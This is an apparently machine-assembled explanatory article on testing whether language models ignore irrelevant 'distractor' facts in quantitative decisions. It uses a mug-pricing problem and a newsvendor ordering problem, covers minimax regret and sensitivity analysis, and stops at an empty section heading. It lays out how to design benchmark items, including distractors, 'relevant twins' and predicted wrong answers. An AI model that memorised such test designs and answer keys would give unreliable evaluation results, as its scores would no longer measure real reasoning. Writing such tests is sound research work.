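# Testing whether language models ignore facts that do not affect a quantitative decision

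## The test and two problems that illustrate it

People now ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, what to charge for a product, how much stock to order and which driver to send where. The text they supply usually includes more than the decision needs, such as the rent, a competitor's price or what the shelves cost last year. A simple test measures whether a model ignores the extra facts. The tester writes a problem with a known best decision and records the model's answer, then adds a plausible fact that doesn't change the best decision and asks again. The added fact is called a distractor, and the problem without it is the clean version. If the model's answer changes, the distractor has misled it.

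A shop sells mugs that cost it 10 each, and at a price of p it sells 100 − 2p mugs a week. The most profitable price is 30. If the problem adds that the shop pays 200 a week in rent, the best price is still 30, because the rent is the same at any price. One model answers 30 both times. Another answers 30 without the rent, but when the rent is included it divides 200 by the 40 mugs the shop sells, treats each mug as costing 15 instead of 10, and recommends 32.50. Its arithmetic is correct, but its advice is wrong and costs the shop 12.50 a week in profit. This loss is the model's regret, which measures how much worse its decision does than the best one. The tester can calculate 32.50 beforehand as the result of the most natural misuse of the rent, so a model that gives exactly that answer has very probably spread the rent over the mugs.

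### The pricing problem

The shop's weekly profit is the margin on a mug times the number of mugs sold:

profit = (p − 10)(100 − 2p) = −2p² + 120p − 1000

Raising the price slightly earns more on each mug that still sells but loses the margin on the mugs that no longer sell. At the best price these effects cancel, so the slope of the profit curve, 120 − 4p, equals zero and p = 30. The shop then sells 40 mugs at a margin of 20 each and earns 800.

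The same profit can be written as 800 − 2(p − 30)², which is more useful for testing because it shows that 30 is the best price and how much profit any other price loses: 2 at a price of 31, 50 at 35, and 200 at 40. Since small mistakes near the peak lose little profit, a distractor can change a model's answer often and still cost little money. Rent subtracts a constant 200 from the formula, which lowers the whole curve but leaves its peak at the same price.

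### Answer, value and decision

Three kinds of question about the mug shop are easy to confuse. "What does the shop earn at a price of 25?" calls for a sum: 50 mugs at a margin of 15 make 750, and nobody chooses anything. "What is the most the shop can earn?" asks for the value of the best outcome, 800. "What should the shop charge?" asks for the best decision, 30. The rent affects these differently, and so does a charge of 4 for the delivery of each mug:

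| Question | Clean version | With rent of 200 a week | With delivery charge of 4 a mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit at a price of 25 | 750 | 550 | 550 |
| Highest possible profit | 800 | 600 | 648 |
| Best price | 30 | 30 | 32 |

At a price of 25, the rent and the delivery charge reduce profit by the same amount, because 50 deliveries at 4 each also come to 200. But only the delivery charge changes the profit on each additional mug. This makes it a useful control, a "relevant twin" of the rent, meaning a similarly worded fact that does change the best decision.

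Existing tests of economic reasoning ask for both values and decisions. In *STEER-ME*, a microeconomics test for language models, Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025) pose profit maximisation either as a question about the highest profit or as a question about how much labour a firm needs to reach it. They also found that models sometimes solved a simpler or different problem from the one asked. A tester who asks for a price and a profit in the same reply has to score them separately. In the mug problem, adding rent lowers the correct profit to 600 but leaves the correct price at 30, so a rule that required the whole reply to stay the same would mark a correct reply wrong.

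### The newsvendor problem

The other base problem, the newsvendor problem, involves uncertainty. A seller chooses how much to order before knowing demand, and leftovers become worthless, like yesterday's newspapers. Each unit costs 3 and sells for 12, and demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 300. These numbers come from an experiment with business students in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution* (Schweitzer and Cachon, 2000).

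Suppose the seller has already ordered q units and considers one more. That unit sells if demand exceeds q, which has probability 1 − q/300, and it then earns 9. Otherwise the seller throws it away and loses 3. Ordering more pays as long as

9 × (1 − q/300) > 3 × (q/300)

which holds while q/300 is below 9/12, or 0.75. The best order is therefore 0.75 × 300 = 225. The figure of 0.75 is the critical ratio, and its general formula is (price − cost) / (price − salvage value), where the salvage value is what a leftover unit still fetches. Expected profit works out at 9q − q²/50. It reaches 1,012.50 at 225 units, against 900 for an order of 150, the average demand.

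Which orders should be scored as correct depends on whether demand is discrete or continuous. Schweitzer and Cachon used whole-number demand from 1 to 300, so the 226th unit adds nothing to average profit, and orders of 225 and 226 are equally good. With demand spread continuously from 0 to 300, 225 is the only best order.

The problem is well suited to testing models because it has an exact solution and decades of data on how people get it wrong. Schweitzer and Cachon's students ordered too little when the margin was high, as it is here, and too much when it was low. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, found the same pattern in GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B, with GPT-4's errors up to 70 percent larger than people's. These models are old now, but a distractor test still needs to separate such errors from the distractor's effect. A model that orders 180 both with and without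 the distractor has solved the problem badly, but the distractor hasn't changed its answer. The tester therefore has to compare the model's answer with its own answer on the clean version as well as with the correct answer, 225.

Rent is a distractor here too. The instructions for human subjects in *Learning-by-Doing in the Newsvendor Problem* gave the same price of 12 and cost of 3, plus a fixed overhead of 200 francs per round. In the version with demand up to 300, such a charge lowers the best expected profit from 1,012.50 to 812.50 but leaves the best order at 225.

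### The method's origin in school arithmetic

The method comes from tests of arithmetic. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school mathematics, and inserted one irrelevant sentence into each, just before the question. They generated the sentences from templates that varied the topic, the person named (a stranger, or a relative of someone in the problem) and the size of the number. They checked by hand that no sentence changed the solution. The resulting dataset, GSM-IC, has 58,052 problems. They tested a sample of 4,000, mostly on OpenAI's code-davinci-002.

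One problem concerns Maria, who pays 8 dollars for a bar of soap that lasts two months and wants a year's supply. The correct answer is 48 dollars. When a sentence was added about a neighbour who buys shampoo every 10 months, the model answered 96 under one style of prompt and 960 under another. The 960 came from including the neighbour's 10 months in the calculation. The 96 came from leaving out the fact that a bar lasts two months, which shows that an irrelevant sentence can cause an error even when its number isn't used.

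With a prompt that showed one worked example of step-by-step reasoning, code-davinci-002 solved 95 percent of the clean problems and 72.4 percent of those with an added sentence. Shi and colleagues had kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, which inflates the clean score, and some of the drop might have followed from any change to the text. Comparing two kinds of added sentence gives safer evidence because both lengthen the problem. Accuracy was 63.1 percent when the sentence matched the problem's topic and 80.7 percent when it did not. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy across all problems with an added sentence to 77.8 percent, and taking the majority of 20 answers raised it to 88.1 percent.

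Shi and colleagues also reported that the model solved only 6 of the 100 base problems correctly with every added sentence in the sample. This is a very strict measure of consistency, because the sample held about 40 variants of each problem. A model that got each variant right 95 percent of the time, independently, would get all 40 right on only about 13 problems in 100. The result therefore does not mean that a typical distractor makes the model fail 94 percent of the time.

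Some newer models are hardly affected by irrelevant facts. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) added irrelevant sentences to 100 problems from GSM8K. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 0.98 on the clean problems to 0.97 on the altered ones, using a score that gives more weight to heavily altered problems, and Google's gemini-2.5-flash went from 0.94 to 0.95. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini fell from 0.89 to 0.68. *DAGGER* (2026), which also added distractors to mathematics problems, found larger drops. One small model fell from 53.7 to 13.0 percent, and models trained to reason at length before answering lost between 14 and 20 points.

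The number of distractors also matters. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) criticized GSM-IC for using only one distractor and short chains of reasoning, and built problems with up to fifteen distractors. On five-step problems, the share of GPT-4.1's solutions with every step correct fell from 26 percent with one distractor to 2 percent with fifteen, though the accuracy of its final answers fell less. None of these three studies tested the leading models of late 2026.

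### Why decisions need a test of their own

GSM-IC allows a distractor sentence only if it leaves the answer to an arithmetic problem unchanged. The mug shop's rent therefore cannot be a distractor in a question about profit, because it changes the profit. In a question about price, the rent is a very good distractor because it is true, concerns money, and matters to the shopkeeper for other reasons. Arithmetic tests have to exclude all facts of this kind.

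The same difference arises in *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a set of 43 planning tasks in which some facts are missing from the model's records. An optimisation program computes which of the missing facts matter. One task is to blend candy for the most profit, which is 2,800 dollars at today's prices. With the outdated price of glucose syrup, the best profit would be 3,250 dollars, but the best blend would be the same. With the outdated price of maltose, the best profit would be 5,110 dollars and the best blend would change. A planner who does not know the true maltose price may fall 9.3 percent short of the best profit even with the safest choice. Both prices would count as relevant if relevance were judged by changes in the best profit. Tang and colleagues instead count a fact as irrelevant to the decision if one plan is best whether or not the fact holds.

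A tester also cannot identify irrelevant facts from a fixed list of topics. A rival's price is irrelevant to the mug shop because the shop's sales depend only on its own price. But economists often use a demand curve in which a firm sells more when its rivals charge more, so the best price rises with the rivals' average price, as in the model of *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026). If the mug shop sold 100 − 2p + r mugs when its rival charged r, a rival's price of 20 would raise the best price from 30 to 35. Even rent can matter. If the shop could stop paying a rent of 900 by closing, it should close, because its mugs earn at most 800 before rent.

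Business text contains many facts that do not affect the decision, and the wording seldom shows which ones they are. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, a planner schedules rides for two vehicles. A note that vehicle 1 must return by 10:00 changes the best plan, but a note that vehicle 2 must return by 10:40 does not. A model that always discards rents and rivals' prices would do well on a test made only of distractors, but it would get the problem wrong when the shop should close. Relevant twins are included to catch this error, called over-filtering, in which a model ignores a fact that matters.

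The form of the decision also affects what a test can detect. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a model named Jev answered a classic question about sunk costs, money already spent that no choice can recover. All 2,000 responses rejected the investment, so a count of decisions would show no effect. But in the original wording, the average probability that Jev gave to investing rose from 1.00 percent to 7.12 or 5.92 percent, depending on the order of the answer options, when the story mentioned earlier spending. A yes-or-no decision doesn't show an influence too weak to change it, but a tester can see a price or an order quantity move by a single unit.

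## When a fact leaves the best decision unchanged

A decision problem consists of a set of allowed decisions and an objective, the quantity used to rank them. For the mug shop, the allowed decisions are prices and the objective is weekly profit. Adding a fact to the text changes the problem. The rent lowers the objective by 200 at every price, while a legal cap on prices would shrink the set of allowed decisions. A fact is decision-irrelevant when at least one decision is best both with and without the fact. A price of 30 is best with and without the rent, so the rent is decision-irrelevant.

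This definition does not involve the best profit. The rent changes the best profit without changing the best price, and other changes can move the best price while the best profit stays the same. Suppose the supplier doubles the cost of a mug to 20 and demand rises to 120 − 2p. The best profit is still 800, but the shop has to charge 40 to earn it, and a price of 30 would earn only 600. In *SAILOR*, Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández (2026) build a system that asks users for the numbers missing from an optimisation problem and then solves it. They similarly warn that reaching the right objective value does not guarantee the intended plan.

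Benchmarks still usually score language models on optimisation by comparing objective values. *ConstraintBench* (2026) lists six that run the model's solver code and compare the resulting value with a reference. *ConstraintBench* instead asks the model for the decision itself, and a distractor test has to do the same.

### How much a fact matters

Tang and colleagues turn the definition into a number. Imagine someone who must commit to a decision without knowing whether the fact holds. For each decision they look at how badly it could turn out in either problem, and they pick the one whose worse outcome is mildest. What they still stand to lose is the regret of the fact, R (Δ in the original notation):

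R = min over x of max{ L(x, P), L(x, Q) }

P is the problem without the fact, Q is the problem with it, and x is any decision. L(x, P) is the loss from choosing x when P is the true problem. It equals the gap between the result of x and the best result, divided by the best result. The loss is capped at 1, and a decision that P does not allow has a loss of 1.

Under the formula, the delivery charge of 4 a mug raises the best price from 30 to 32 and lowers the maximum profit from 800 to 648.

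| Price | Loss without the charge | Loss with the charge | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 1.23% | 1.23% |
| 31.05 | 0.28% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 32 | 1.00% | 0 | 1.00% |

The safest price is about 31.05, where the two losses are equal, so R is 0.0028. For the rent, a price of 30 loses nothing in either problem, so R is 0.

Losses are never negative, so the larger of two losses is zero only when both are zero. R is therefore zero exactly when some decision is best in both problems, which is the definition of a decision-irrelevant fact. Learning whether such a fact holds is worth nothing, because information has no value if it will not change the decision (a rule in tutorial slides on *Value-of-Information*).

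R is the loss of someone who hedges as well as possible. A model that reads about the delivery charge and ignores it doesn't hedge, so it answers 30 and loses 1.23 percent, more than four times R. A tester can therefore use R to determine whether a fact is a distractor or a relevant twin, and the loss from the model's own answer to measure how much the model got wrong.

Tang and colleagues take the formula, minimax regret, from Savage's 1951 work on statistical decisions. Operations researchers use it to choose plans that hold up under uncertainty. According to *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (2015), they usually apply it where only the objective is uncertain, so every plan stays possible. Facts in a planning task often affect which plans are possible. For example, a note that a driver must be back by 10:00 can make a route impossible, and an impossible route has no cost to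 compare with the best one. Such a route therefore gets the fixed loss of 1. If no plan works both with and without the fact, R is 1.

Measuring losses as shares of the best result can make the same mistake look bigger when an irrelevant fact is added. A price of 32.50 costs the shop 12.50 a week with or without rent, but that is 1.6 percent of the best result without rent (800) and 2.1 percent of the best result with rent (600). The share is also undefined if the best result is zero, as it would be with a rent of exactly 800.

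### The candy blend

In Tang and colleagues' candy task, R can be very different from the change in the best profit. Correcting the outdated price of glucose syrup cuts the best profit by 14 percent, and correcting the price of maltose cuts it by 45 percent. But when the planner knows all the other facts, R is 0 for the syrup and 0.093 for the maltose.

Asking about the syrup would not have helped a planner avoid the 14 percent drop, because the same blend is best at either price. Most of the 45 percent drop is also unavoidable, and only the part that depends on the choice of blend counts towards R.

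A linear program shows most easily why one price change can alter the best plan while another leaves it unchanged. In a linear program, the objective and the limits are linear in the amounts chosen, so the allowed plans form a shape with flat sides, and a best plan always lies at one of its corners. Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty*, assign to each corner the set of cost combinations for which that corner is best. These sets are cones that together cover every possible combination of costs. A price change leaves the best plan unchanged if the old and new costs lie in the same cone, however far apart they are, but even a small change alters the plan if it crosses a boundary between cones.

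Some costs can never change which plan is best. Bennouna and colleagues separate out the part of the cost that is the same for every allowed plan. Suppose a firm choosing a delivery route must deliver exactly 40 mugs. A delivery charge of 4 a mug adds 160 to the cost of every route, so it cannot affect the choice, although the same charge raises the mug shop's best price by 2. Their main example is a city that wants the cheapest subway line between two points in the north. The cost of digging in the far south may be very uncertain, but it is unlikely to affect the route. Their method identifies which costs the city has to measure.

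### Facts that matter only together

Suppose the mug shop's supplier can deliver at most 45 mugs a week. At a price of 30 the shop sells 40, so the limit changes nothing. Or suppose that demand rises by 20 percent at every price, from 100 − 2p to 120 − 2.4p. Profit is then 1.2 times what it was at every price, and the best price is still 30. Both facts are decision-irrelevant alone, but not together:

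| Facts in the text | Mugs wanted at a price of 30 | Best price | Best profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 30 | 800 |
| Limit of 45 mugs | 40 | 30 | 800 |
| Demand up 20% | 48 | 30 | 960 |
| Both | 48 | 31.25 | 956.25 |

With both facts, customers want 48 mugs at a price of 30, but the shop has only 45. Its best price is 31.25, where demand falls to 45 (120 − 2.4p = 45). Keeping the price at 30 would earn a profit of 900, which is 56.25, or 5.9 percent, less than at 31.25. Once the shop knows about the higher demand, R for the supply limit is about 0.0035 instead of 0. A test that put both "distractors" in one problem and expected the answer 30 would mark the best answer, 31.25, wrong.

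Tang and colleagues found the same effect in a door-to-door ride task, where a planner schedules two vehicles to keep the total distance short. The records omit a rule that no passenger may ride for more than 25 minutes. If the planner knows only the records, R for this limit is 0, because at least one of the best schedules already meets it. If the planner also knows the other missing facts, R is 0.141. None of the schedules that are best without the limit meet it, and adding it increases the shortest possible total distance by 14.1 percent.

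A fact can also matter less once other facts are known. The note that vehicle 1 must return by 10:00 instead of 11:40 has an R of 0.353 for a planner who knows only the records, but 0.007 for one who knows everything else. Tang and colleagues therefore compute R for each fact in both cases, and call a fact relevant if either value is above zero.

Even these two checks can miss a case where a fact matters. Suppose a third fact about the mug shop is that a neighbouring shop will supply up to 10 more mugs a week at the usual cost of 10. The supply limit of 45 is irrelevant by itself. It is also irrelevant when the shop knows about both the higher demand and the neighbour, because 55 available mugs cover the 48 that customers want. But the limit changes the best price when the shop knows about the higher demand and not the neighbour. Tang and colleagues note that a zero holds only for the background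 in which they checked it.

Decision theorists have studied such combinations in terms of the value of information. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bet on whether two coin flips match. Seeing one coin doesn't help, because the other is equally likely to match it or not, but seeing both reveals whether they match. Krause and Guestrin, in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014), prove that the value of information need not shrink as other information accumulates, even in quite simple statistical models. They explain that it may take several observations to justify a change of action.

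A fact can therefore be irrelevant in one text and relevant in another. Including or omitting each of n added facts gives 2ⁿ possible texts, counting the clean version. Five facts give 32 texts, and the fifteen distractors that Yang and colleagues used in their mathematics problems give 32,768. The tester has to check only the combinations that the test will show to a model, but has to check each of those as a whole.

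### Ties

The definition requires only that at least one decision be best in both problems, so when several decisions tie for best, a model can change its answer without making a mistake. For example, in the newsvendor problem with whole-number demand from 1 to 300, orders of 225 and 226 both earn 1,017 on average, so a model that moves from 225 to 226 when a distractor appears is still correct.

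A fact can also break a tie. If the supplier sells only in crates of 25, an order of 225 is still best but 226 is no longer possible. R is 0 because 225 is best in both problems, but a model that first answered 226 has to change its answer to be right. A rule that the order must be even leaves 226 as the best order, and its R is also 0. Each rule removes the tied answer that the other allows, so a text containing both rules out 225 and 226. The order must then be a multiple of 50, and the best choice is 250, which earns 1,005.

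A test should therefore use problems with a single best decision, and the tester has to check this again after adding each fact, because a fact can create a tie as well as break one. The mug problem has a single best price, since every price other than 30 earns less. In a linear program, the tester can look for ties using the reduced costs that solvers report, as Jensen and Bard explain in their textbook notes, *Sensitivity Analysis*. Each option that the best plan leaves out has a reduced cost, the amount by which profit falls for every unit of that option forced into the plan. If an unused option has a reduced cost of zero, the planner may be able to add it without lowering profit, so there may be several best plans. For problems with whole-number or yes-or-no choices, the tester can forbid the best plan, solve again and check whether the new result is worse.

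Near-ties cause milder trouble. *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* (2025) describes a small problem with one best value, 100, and infinitely many plans that reach it. Accepting plans 1 percent short of the best improves a secondary goal a hundredfold. If the text of a test mentions a secondary goal, such as keeping customers happy, a model may sensibly give up a tiny profit for it. Scoring rules also create near-ties. In their sessions with human participants, Tang and colleagues counted a plan as optimal if it came within 0.1 percent of the best result. The mug shop's profit is nearly flat around its peak, so that rule would accept any price from 29.37 to 30.63 and hide small effects of a distractor.

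### Proving it or solving it

One way to verify that a fact is irrelevant is to prove it for a whole range of numbers. If the mug shop must stay open and pays rent F, its profit at price p is 800 − F − 2(p − 30)², which peaks at a price of 30 for any F. The tester can then draw a new rent for every copy of the problem without checking each one. A proof can also cover two facts at once. If demand rises by a share g and the supplier can provide at most K mugs, customers want 40 × (1 + g) mugs at a price of 30, and 30 remains the best price as long as K is at least that number. With K at 45, demand can rise by up to 12.5 percent without changing the best price.

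For linear programs, textbook sensitivity analysis can often show whether a fact affects the best plan. Jensen and Bard show how to find the range over which a single number can move before the best plan changes. In one of their examples, the profit per unit of one product can fall by 0.2 or rise by 0.1 and the plan stays the same. At either end of that range, another plan is equally good. If the best plan doesn't reach a limit, the limit can fall by the unused amount or rise by any amount without changing the plan. For example, if the limit is 45 mugs and the best plan sells 40, the limit can fall by 5.

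Within some of the ranges that solvers print, though, the best decision still changes. When the plan uses a limit up completely, the range shows how far the limit can move before a different set of activities becomes best, but the amounts of those activities change throughout the range. In an example from Jensen and Bard, such a limit can fall by 2.8 or rise by 3.0, and over that range the amount of one product goes from 0.4 to 6.2. A tester who assumed that the limit didn't matter within the range would label a highly relevant fact a distractor.

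These ranges also assume that only one number changes at a time. When two change together, the safe region is a polygon, like the one defined by the mug shop's condition on K and g. *The Tolerance Approach to Sensitivity Analysis in Linear Programming* gives a simpler guarantee, a single percentage within which all the selected numbers can change independently without changing the solution. For the mug shop's limit of 45 and demand of 40, this percentage is 5.9, because lowering the limit and raising demand by 5.9 percent brings both to about 42.4.

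Ties are less of a concern inside a range of prices where one plan is proved best. Suppose costs are linear and a second plan ties with the best one at a price strictly inside the range. The difference between their costs is a straight line in the price, so unless the plans tie at every price, the second plan would be better on one side of that point, which contradicts the proof. Bennouna and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for linear programs. Linearity also lets a tester check a range of prices from its two ends, because a plan that is best at the lowest and highest prices is best at every price in between.

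The other way is to run a solver on the problem with the fact and on a clean version without it. The tester then checks whether the clean version's best plan is still allowed, and still reaches the best value, in the problem with the fact. This check is sufficient if the clean version has only one best plan. Simply comparing the two plans the solver returns can mislead, because when several plans tie for best, it may return a different one each time even though one plan is best in both versions.

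Tang and colleagues compute R with a shortcut when a fact only rules out plans and leaves the costs unchanged. The safest plan is then the cheapest one the fact still allows. This plan is optimal if the fact holds, and otherwise it costs more than necessary by the difference between the lowest cost with the fact and the lowest cost without it. R is that difference divided by the lowest cost without the fact, capped at 1. The shortcut doesn't work when a fact changes prices, as in the candy blend, or moves a time window, which rules out some plans and admits others. In those cases, they run the solver once more to find a plan that is allowed in both versions and makes the larger of its two losses as small as possible.

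Solver checks cover only the numbers that the tester tries. To find which numbers in a problem matter most, Sadeghi and colleagues multiplied each one by 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 2 and solved again, recording changes in the objective, the plan and whether any plan was still possible. This method is good for finding relevant facts but gives only weak evidence that a fact is irrelevant, since a limit may start to bind at an untested value or combination of values. Sadeghi and colleagues also warn that such estimates can be unstable near the solver's tolerances, the small errors at which it stops. On two of the 43 tasks, Tang and colleagues' solver could not prove that it had found the best plan, so they give an interval for R instead of a number. If the interval includes both zero and positive values, the fact may still be relevant, and a tester cannot use it as a distractor until a longer run or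 a proof shows that it is irrelevant.

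## Types of distractor and the proof each one needs

Most facts a tester might add to the mug shop or newsvendor problem belong to a few types, and for each type a short proof covers a range of numbers. Each proof depends on a condition, such as a rival keeping its price, which the tester must state in the prompt. Before testing any model, the tester should also prepare a relevant twin and a predicted wrong answer, which is the number a model would give if it used the fact in the most natural mistaken way.

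### Capacity limits

One distractor is "The supplier can deliver at most 60 mugs a week." The shop sells 40 mugs at its best price of 30, so the limit makes no difference there. It matters only at prices below 20, where customers want more than 60 mugs. Between 10 and 20 the shop earns less than it would without the limit, and below 10 it loses money on every mug either way, so 30 is still the best price.

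The same reasoning works for any problem. If a fact only removes other decisions or makes them worse, and doesn't change the result of the best decision, that decision is still best. If the clean version had a single best decision, such a fact can't create a tie either, because every other decision was already worse and hasn't improved.

For the mug shop, the proof holds for any limit of 40 or more. The relevant twin is the same sentence with a limit of 30. At a price of 30, the shop would run out after 30 mugs and earn 600. It would earn 750 by raising the price to 35, where customers want exactly 30 mugs.

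Gallego and van Ryzin (1994), in *Optimal Dynamic Pricing of Inventories*, prove the general rule for a seller with a fixed stock and a fixed time to sell it. If demand is certain, the best price is the higher of the best price with unlimited stock and the run-out price, at which the stock lasts exactly to the end. With K mugs, the shop's run-out price is 50 − K/2, or 20 for 60 mugs and 35 for 30. The same formula gives the predicted wrong answer, because a model that treats the limit as a target picks 20 to sell all 60 mugs and earns 600 instead of 800.

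Rewording the delivery limit as "The shop has 60 mugs in stock" can change the best price. If the shop has already paid for those mugs and cannot use unsold ones later, the 10 a mug is spent whatever price it sets, so it should maximise revenue, like the seller in Gallego and van Ryzin's model. Revenue, p(100 − 2p), peaks at a price of 25, where the shop sells 50 of its 60 mugs, so the "distractor" has lowered the best price from 30 to 25. The tester can avoid this by writing that the shop pays 10 only for each mug it sells.

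For a stock limit to be irrelevant, demand also has to be certain. Random demand can exceed a limit that is above average sales, so the limit can still change the best price. *Optimal Dynamic Pricing of Inventories* includes an example where the seller would charge 1.00 with unlimited stock and sell 10 items on average. The best single price is 1.16 with 12 items in stock and 1.05 with 15, and with 20 it rounds to 1.00.

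In the newsvendor problem, "The storeroom holds 250 units" rules out only orders above 250, so 225 is still best. A storeroom for 200 units rules out 225. Expected profit rises with each unit up to 225, so the best remaining order is 200, which earns 1,000 instead of 1,012.50. The predicted wrong answer under the harmless limit is to fill the storeroom with 250 units, which also earns 1,000. Filling the capacity therefore loses 1.2 percent of the best result here, compared with 25 percent in the mug shop, so a test that measures only money will be much less sensitive with the newsvendor version.

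A distractor and its twin should share their wording, or a model can tell them apart by style. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of business optimisation tasks for AI agents, lists both susceptibility to distractors and an opposite failure it calls constraint blindness, in which the agent overlooks a real limit because the text states it in ordinary business language. One example is a quality inspection team that can process only 200 metres per shift. If the twin's limit were worded like this and the distractor's were given as "a maximum capacity of 60", a model could fail on the twin because of its phrasing. Tang and colleagues avoid the problem by giving both facts the same form and changing only the object, such as the vehicle with the early return. In the mug shop, changing 60 to 30 is enough.

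### Competitors' prices

The shop can ignore the sentence "A rival across the street sells a similar mug for 26" only if 100 − 2p already describes its sales while the rival charges 26, and the formula alone doesn't guarantee that.

Sellers often use demand formulas that include only their own price. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015), in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, examined a conjecture that such a formula may account for competition anyway, because the data behind it come from a market with competitors. They analysed two competing sellers who each fitted such a model to their own past prices and sales. Depending on what the sellers knew and how they estimated demand, prices could settle at the Nash equilibrium, where neither seller gains by changing its price alone, at the prices the two would choose if they cooperated, or at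 many other levels that depended on where the sellers started. A reader who sees a rival's price next to an unexplained demand formula therefore has good reason to doubt the formula.

The tester can remove the doubt with one sentence: "While the rival charges 26, the shop sells 100 − 2p mugs a week at a price of p, and the rival will not change its price." Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, a study of remarks that mislead pricing models, formalise the reason why such a sentence is enough. They imagine a rule β that turns a text c into beliefs about everything that bears on the decision, including what will happen afterwards. The argument for an added remark w then runs as follows:

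1. Suppose the text fully specifies demand and the reader treats that specification as authoritative. Suppose also that w changes neither this trust nor any other belief that bears on the decision. Then β(c with w) = β(c).
2. A reader with the same beliefs, the same aims and the same available actions faces the same maximisation problem.
3. If that problem has a single best action, or the reader breaks ties by a fixed rule, the best action is the same with and without w.

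Steps 2 and 3 are nearly automatic, but the conditions of step 1 are harder to meet. Lee and Park point out that knowing the demand function doesn't by itself make remarks about a rival's future behaviour redundant. Each firm's sales in their simulated market depend on every firm's price. By their calculation, when two firms are at equilibrium, one firm's best price rises by about 0.42 for each 1 that the other's price rises. A firm could therefore know the demand function perfectly and still need to forecast its rival's price. The mug shop needs no forecast only because the prompt fixes the rival's price at 26. Without the second half of the tester's sentence, a model that allowed for a price war when setting its price would not clearly be wrong.

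This sufficiency argument is stricter than the definition of a decision-irrelevant fact. A fact that changes no relevant belief can't change the decision, but many facts change beliefs without changing the decision. For example, the reader learns something new about the shop from the delivery limit of 60 mugs, but the decision stays the same. The sufficiency argument suits facts that never enter the problem, while a fact like the delivery limit needs a proof about profits.

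It also covers a change of format. A rival's price shown as 2,600 cents gives a reader the same information as one shown as 26. Lee and Park warn that the formats are not equivalent if the new one shows more or fewer digits, because the information has changed.

In the relevant twin, the rival has raised its price to 26 and the shop now sells 8 more mugs a week at every price. Demand becomes 108 − 2p and the best price is 32, with a profit of 968. A model that ignored the change and kept 30 would earn 960, only 8 less, so the tester has to check the price to detect this over-filtering. For the distractor, the predicted wrong answer is 26, which matches the rival's price and costs the shop 32 a week. The other natural mistake is to undercut the rival by 1, which costs 50.

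Lee and Park also prove a result about texts that differ only in a remark, where the two versions should lead to different beliefs. A filter that deletes such remarks makes the texts identical, and no rule applied to the filtered text can recover the difference. In the mug shop example, the best price is 30 with the distractor and 32 with its twin, so a model that drops every sentence about rivals gives the same answer to both and must get at least one wrong.

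### Seasonal remarks

If the seller is ordering for a day in June, the statement "Demand is 20 percent higher in December" is about a different period, and the sufficiency argument applies as long as nothing connects the two periods.

Stock is the most obvious connection between periods. In the experiment by Schweitzer and Cachon, leftovers are worthless, so no stock carries over. Liu and colleagues gave language models a prompt that ran over 15 rounds, but it set the salvage value at zero, so each round was still a separate decision. If the seller could keep leftovers for the next day, each one would save the 3 that a new unit costs. Ordering too many would then cost nothing as long as another day of sales followed, and the best order would be the full 300. *Multi-period Newsvendor Model* (2026) compares three versions of the model for a producer whose stock does carry over. The version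 that adjusts each batch for the leftovers expected when the order is due was more robust than the other two when the assumed distribution of demand was wrong. For such a producer, demand in neighbouring periods affects the decision.

Future prices can also affect the best price now if customers anticipate them. Liu and van Ryzin write in *Strategic Capacity Rationing to Induce Early Purchases* that the typical pricing model treats customers as myopic, so they buy whenever the price is below the most they would pay, without anticipating future prices. For myopic customers, "The shop cuts its prices every January" is irrelevant to the best price in December. But customers who are willing to wait would buy less in December if they expected the cut. So the tester should state that customers don't wait for later prices, or that the demand formula already accounts for waiting.

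In the mug shop, a 20 percent rise in demand at every price leaves the best price at 30 even when it applies to the current week, because it multiplies the profit at every price by 1.2. Gallego and van Ryzin prove a similar result for a selling season in which demand at every price rises and falls by a common factor. With unlimited stock, the best price stays the same throughout the season, and the changes in demand affect the price only through the run-out price. The rise is therefore a distractor only while the shop has enough mugs to meet the higher demand at 30.

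For the same reason, a 10 percent tax on the shop's profit is a distractor, but a 10 percent levy on its sales is not. With the levy, the shop keeps 0.9p on each mug but still pays 10 for it, so the best price moves to 30.56.

"Sales are 20 percent higher this week at every price" has a relevant twin that differs by one word: "Sales are 20 mugs higher this week at every price." In the relevant version, demand is 120 − 2p and the best price is 35. A model can also reach 35 on the distractor if it raises the 100 in the demand formula to 120 but leaves the 2 unchanged. The other natural mistake is to raise the price by 20 percent, from 30 to 36. The best profit under the distractor is 960. A price of 35 earns 60 less than that, and a price of 36 earns 86.40 less.

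The best order quantity, by contrast, changes if the 20 percent applies to the day the newsvendor is ordering for. Demand then runs from 0 to 360, and the best order rises from 225 to 270. Ordering 270 earns 1,215 on average, while ordering 225 would earn 1,181.25. Changing the date of the order therefore turns the distractor into its twin. The predicted wrong answer for a June order is 270, which is the right answer for December. Ordering 270 for June would earn 40.50 less on average than the 1,012.50 from the best June order.

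The twin needs to state precisely how demand rises. "20 percent higher" can mean that every possible demand grows by a fifth, or that average demand rises from 150 to 180 while the spread stays the same. Under the second reading, demand runs from 30 to 330 and the best order is 255. Giving the new range in the prompt removes the ambiguity.

### Fixed and sunk costs

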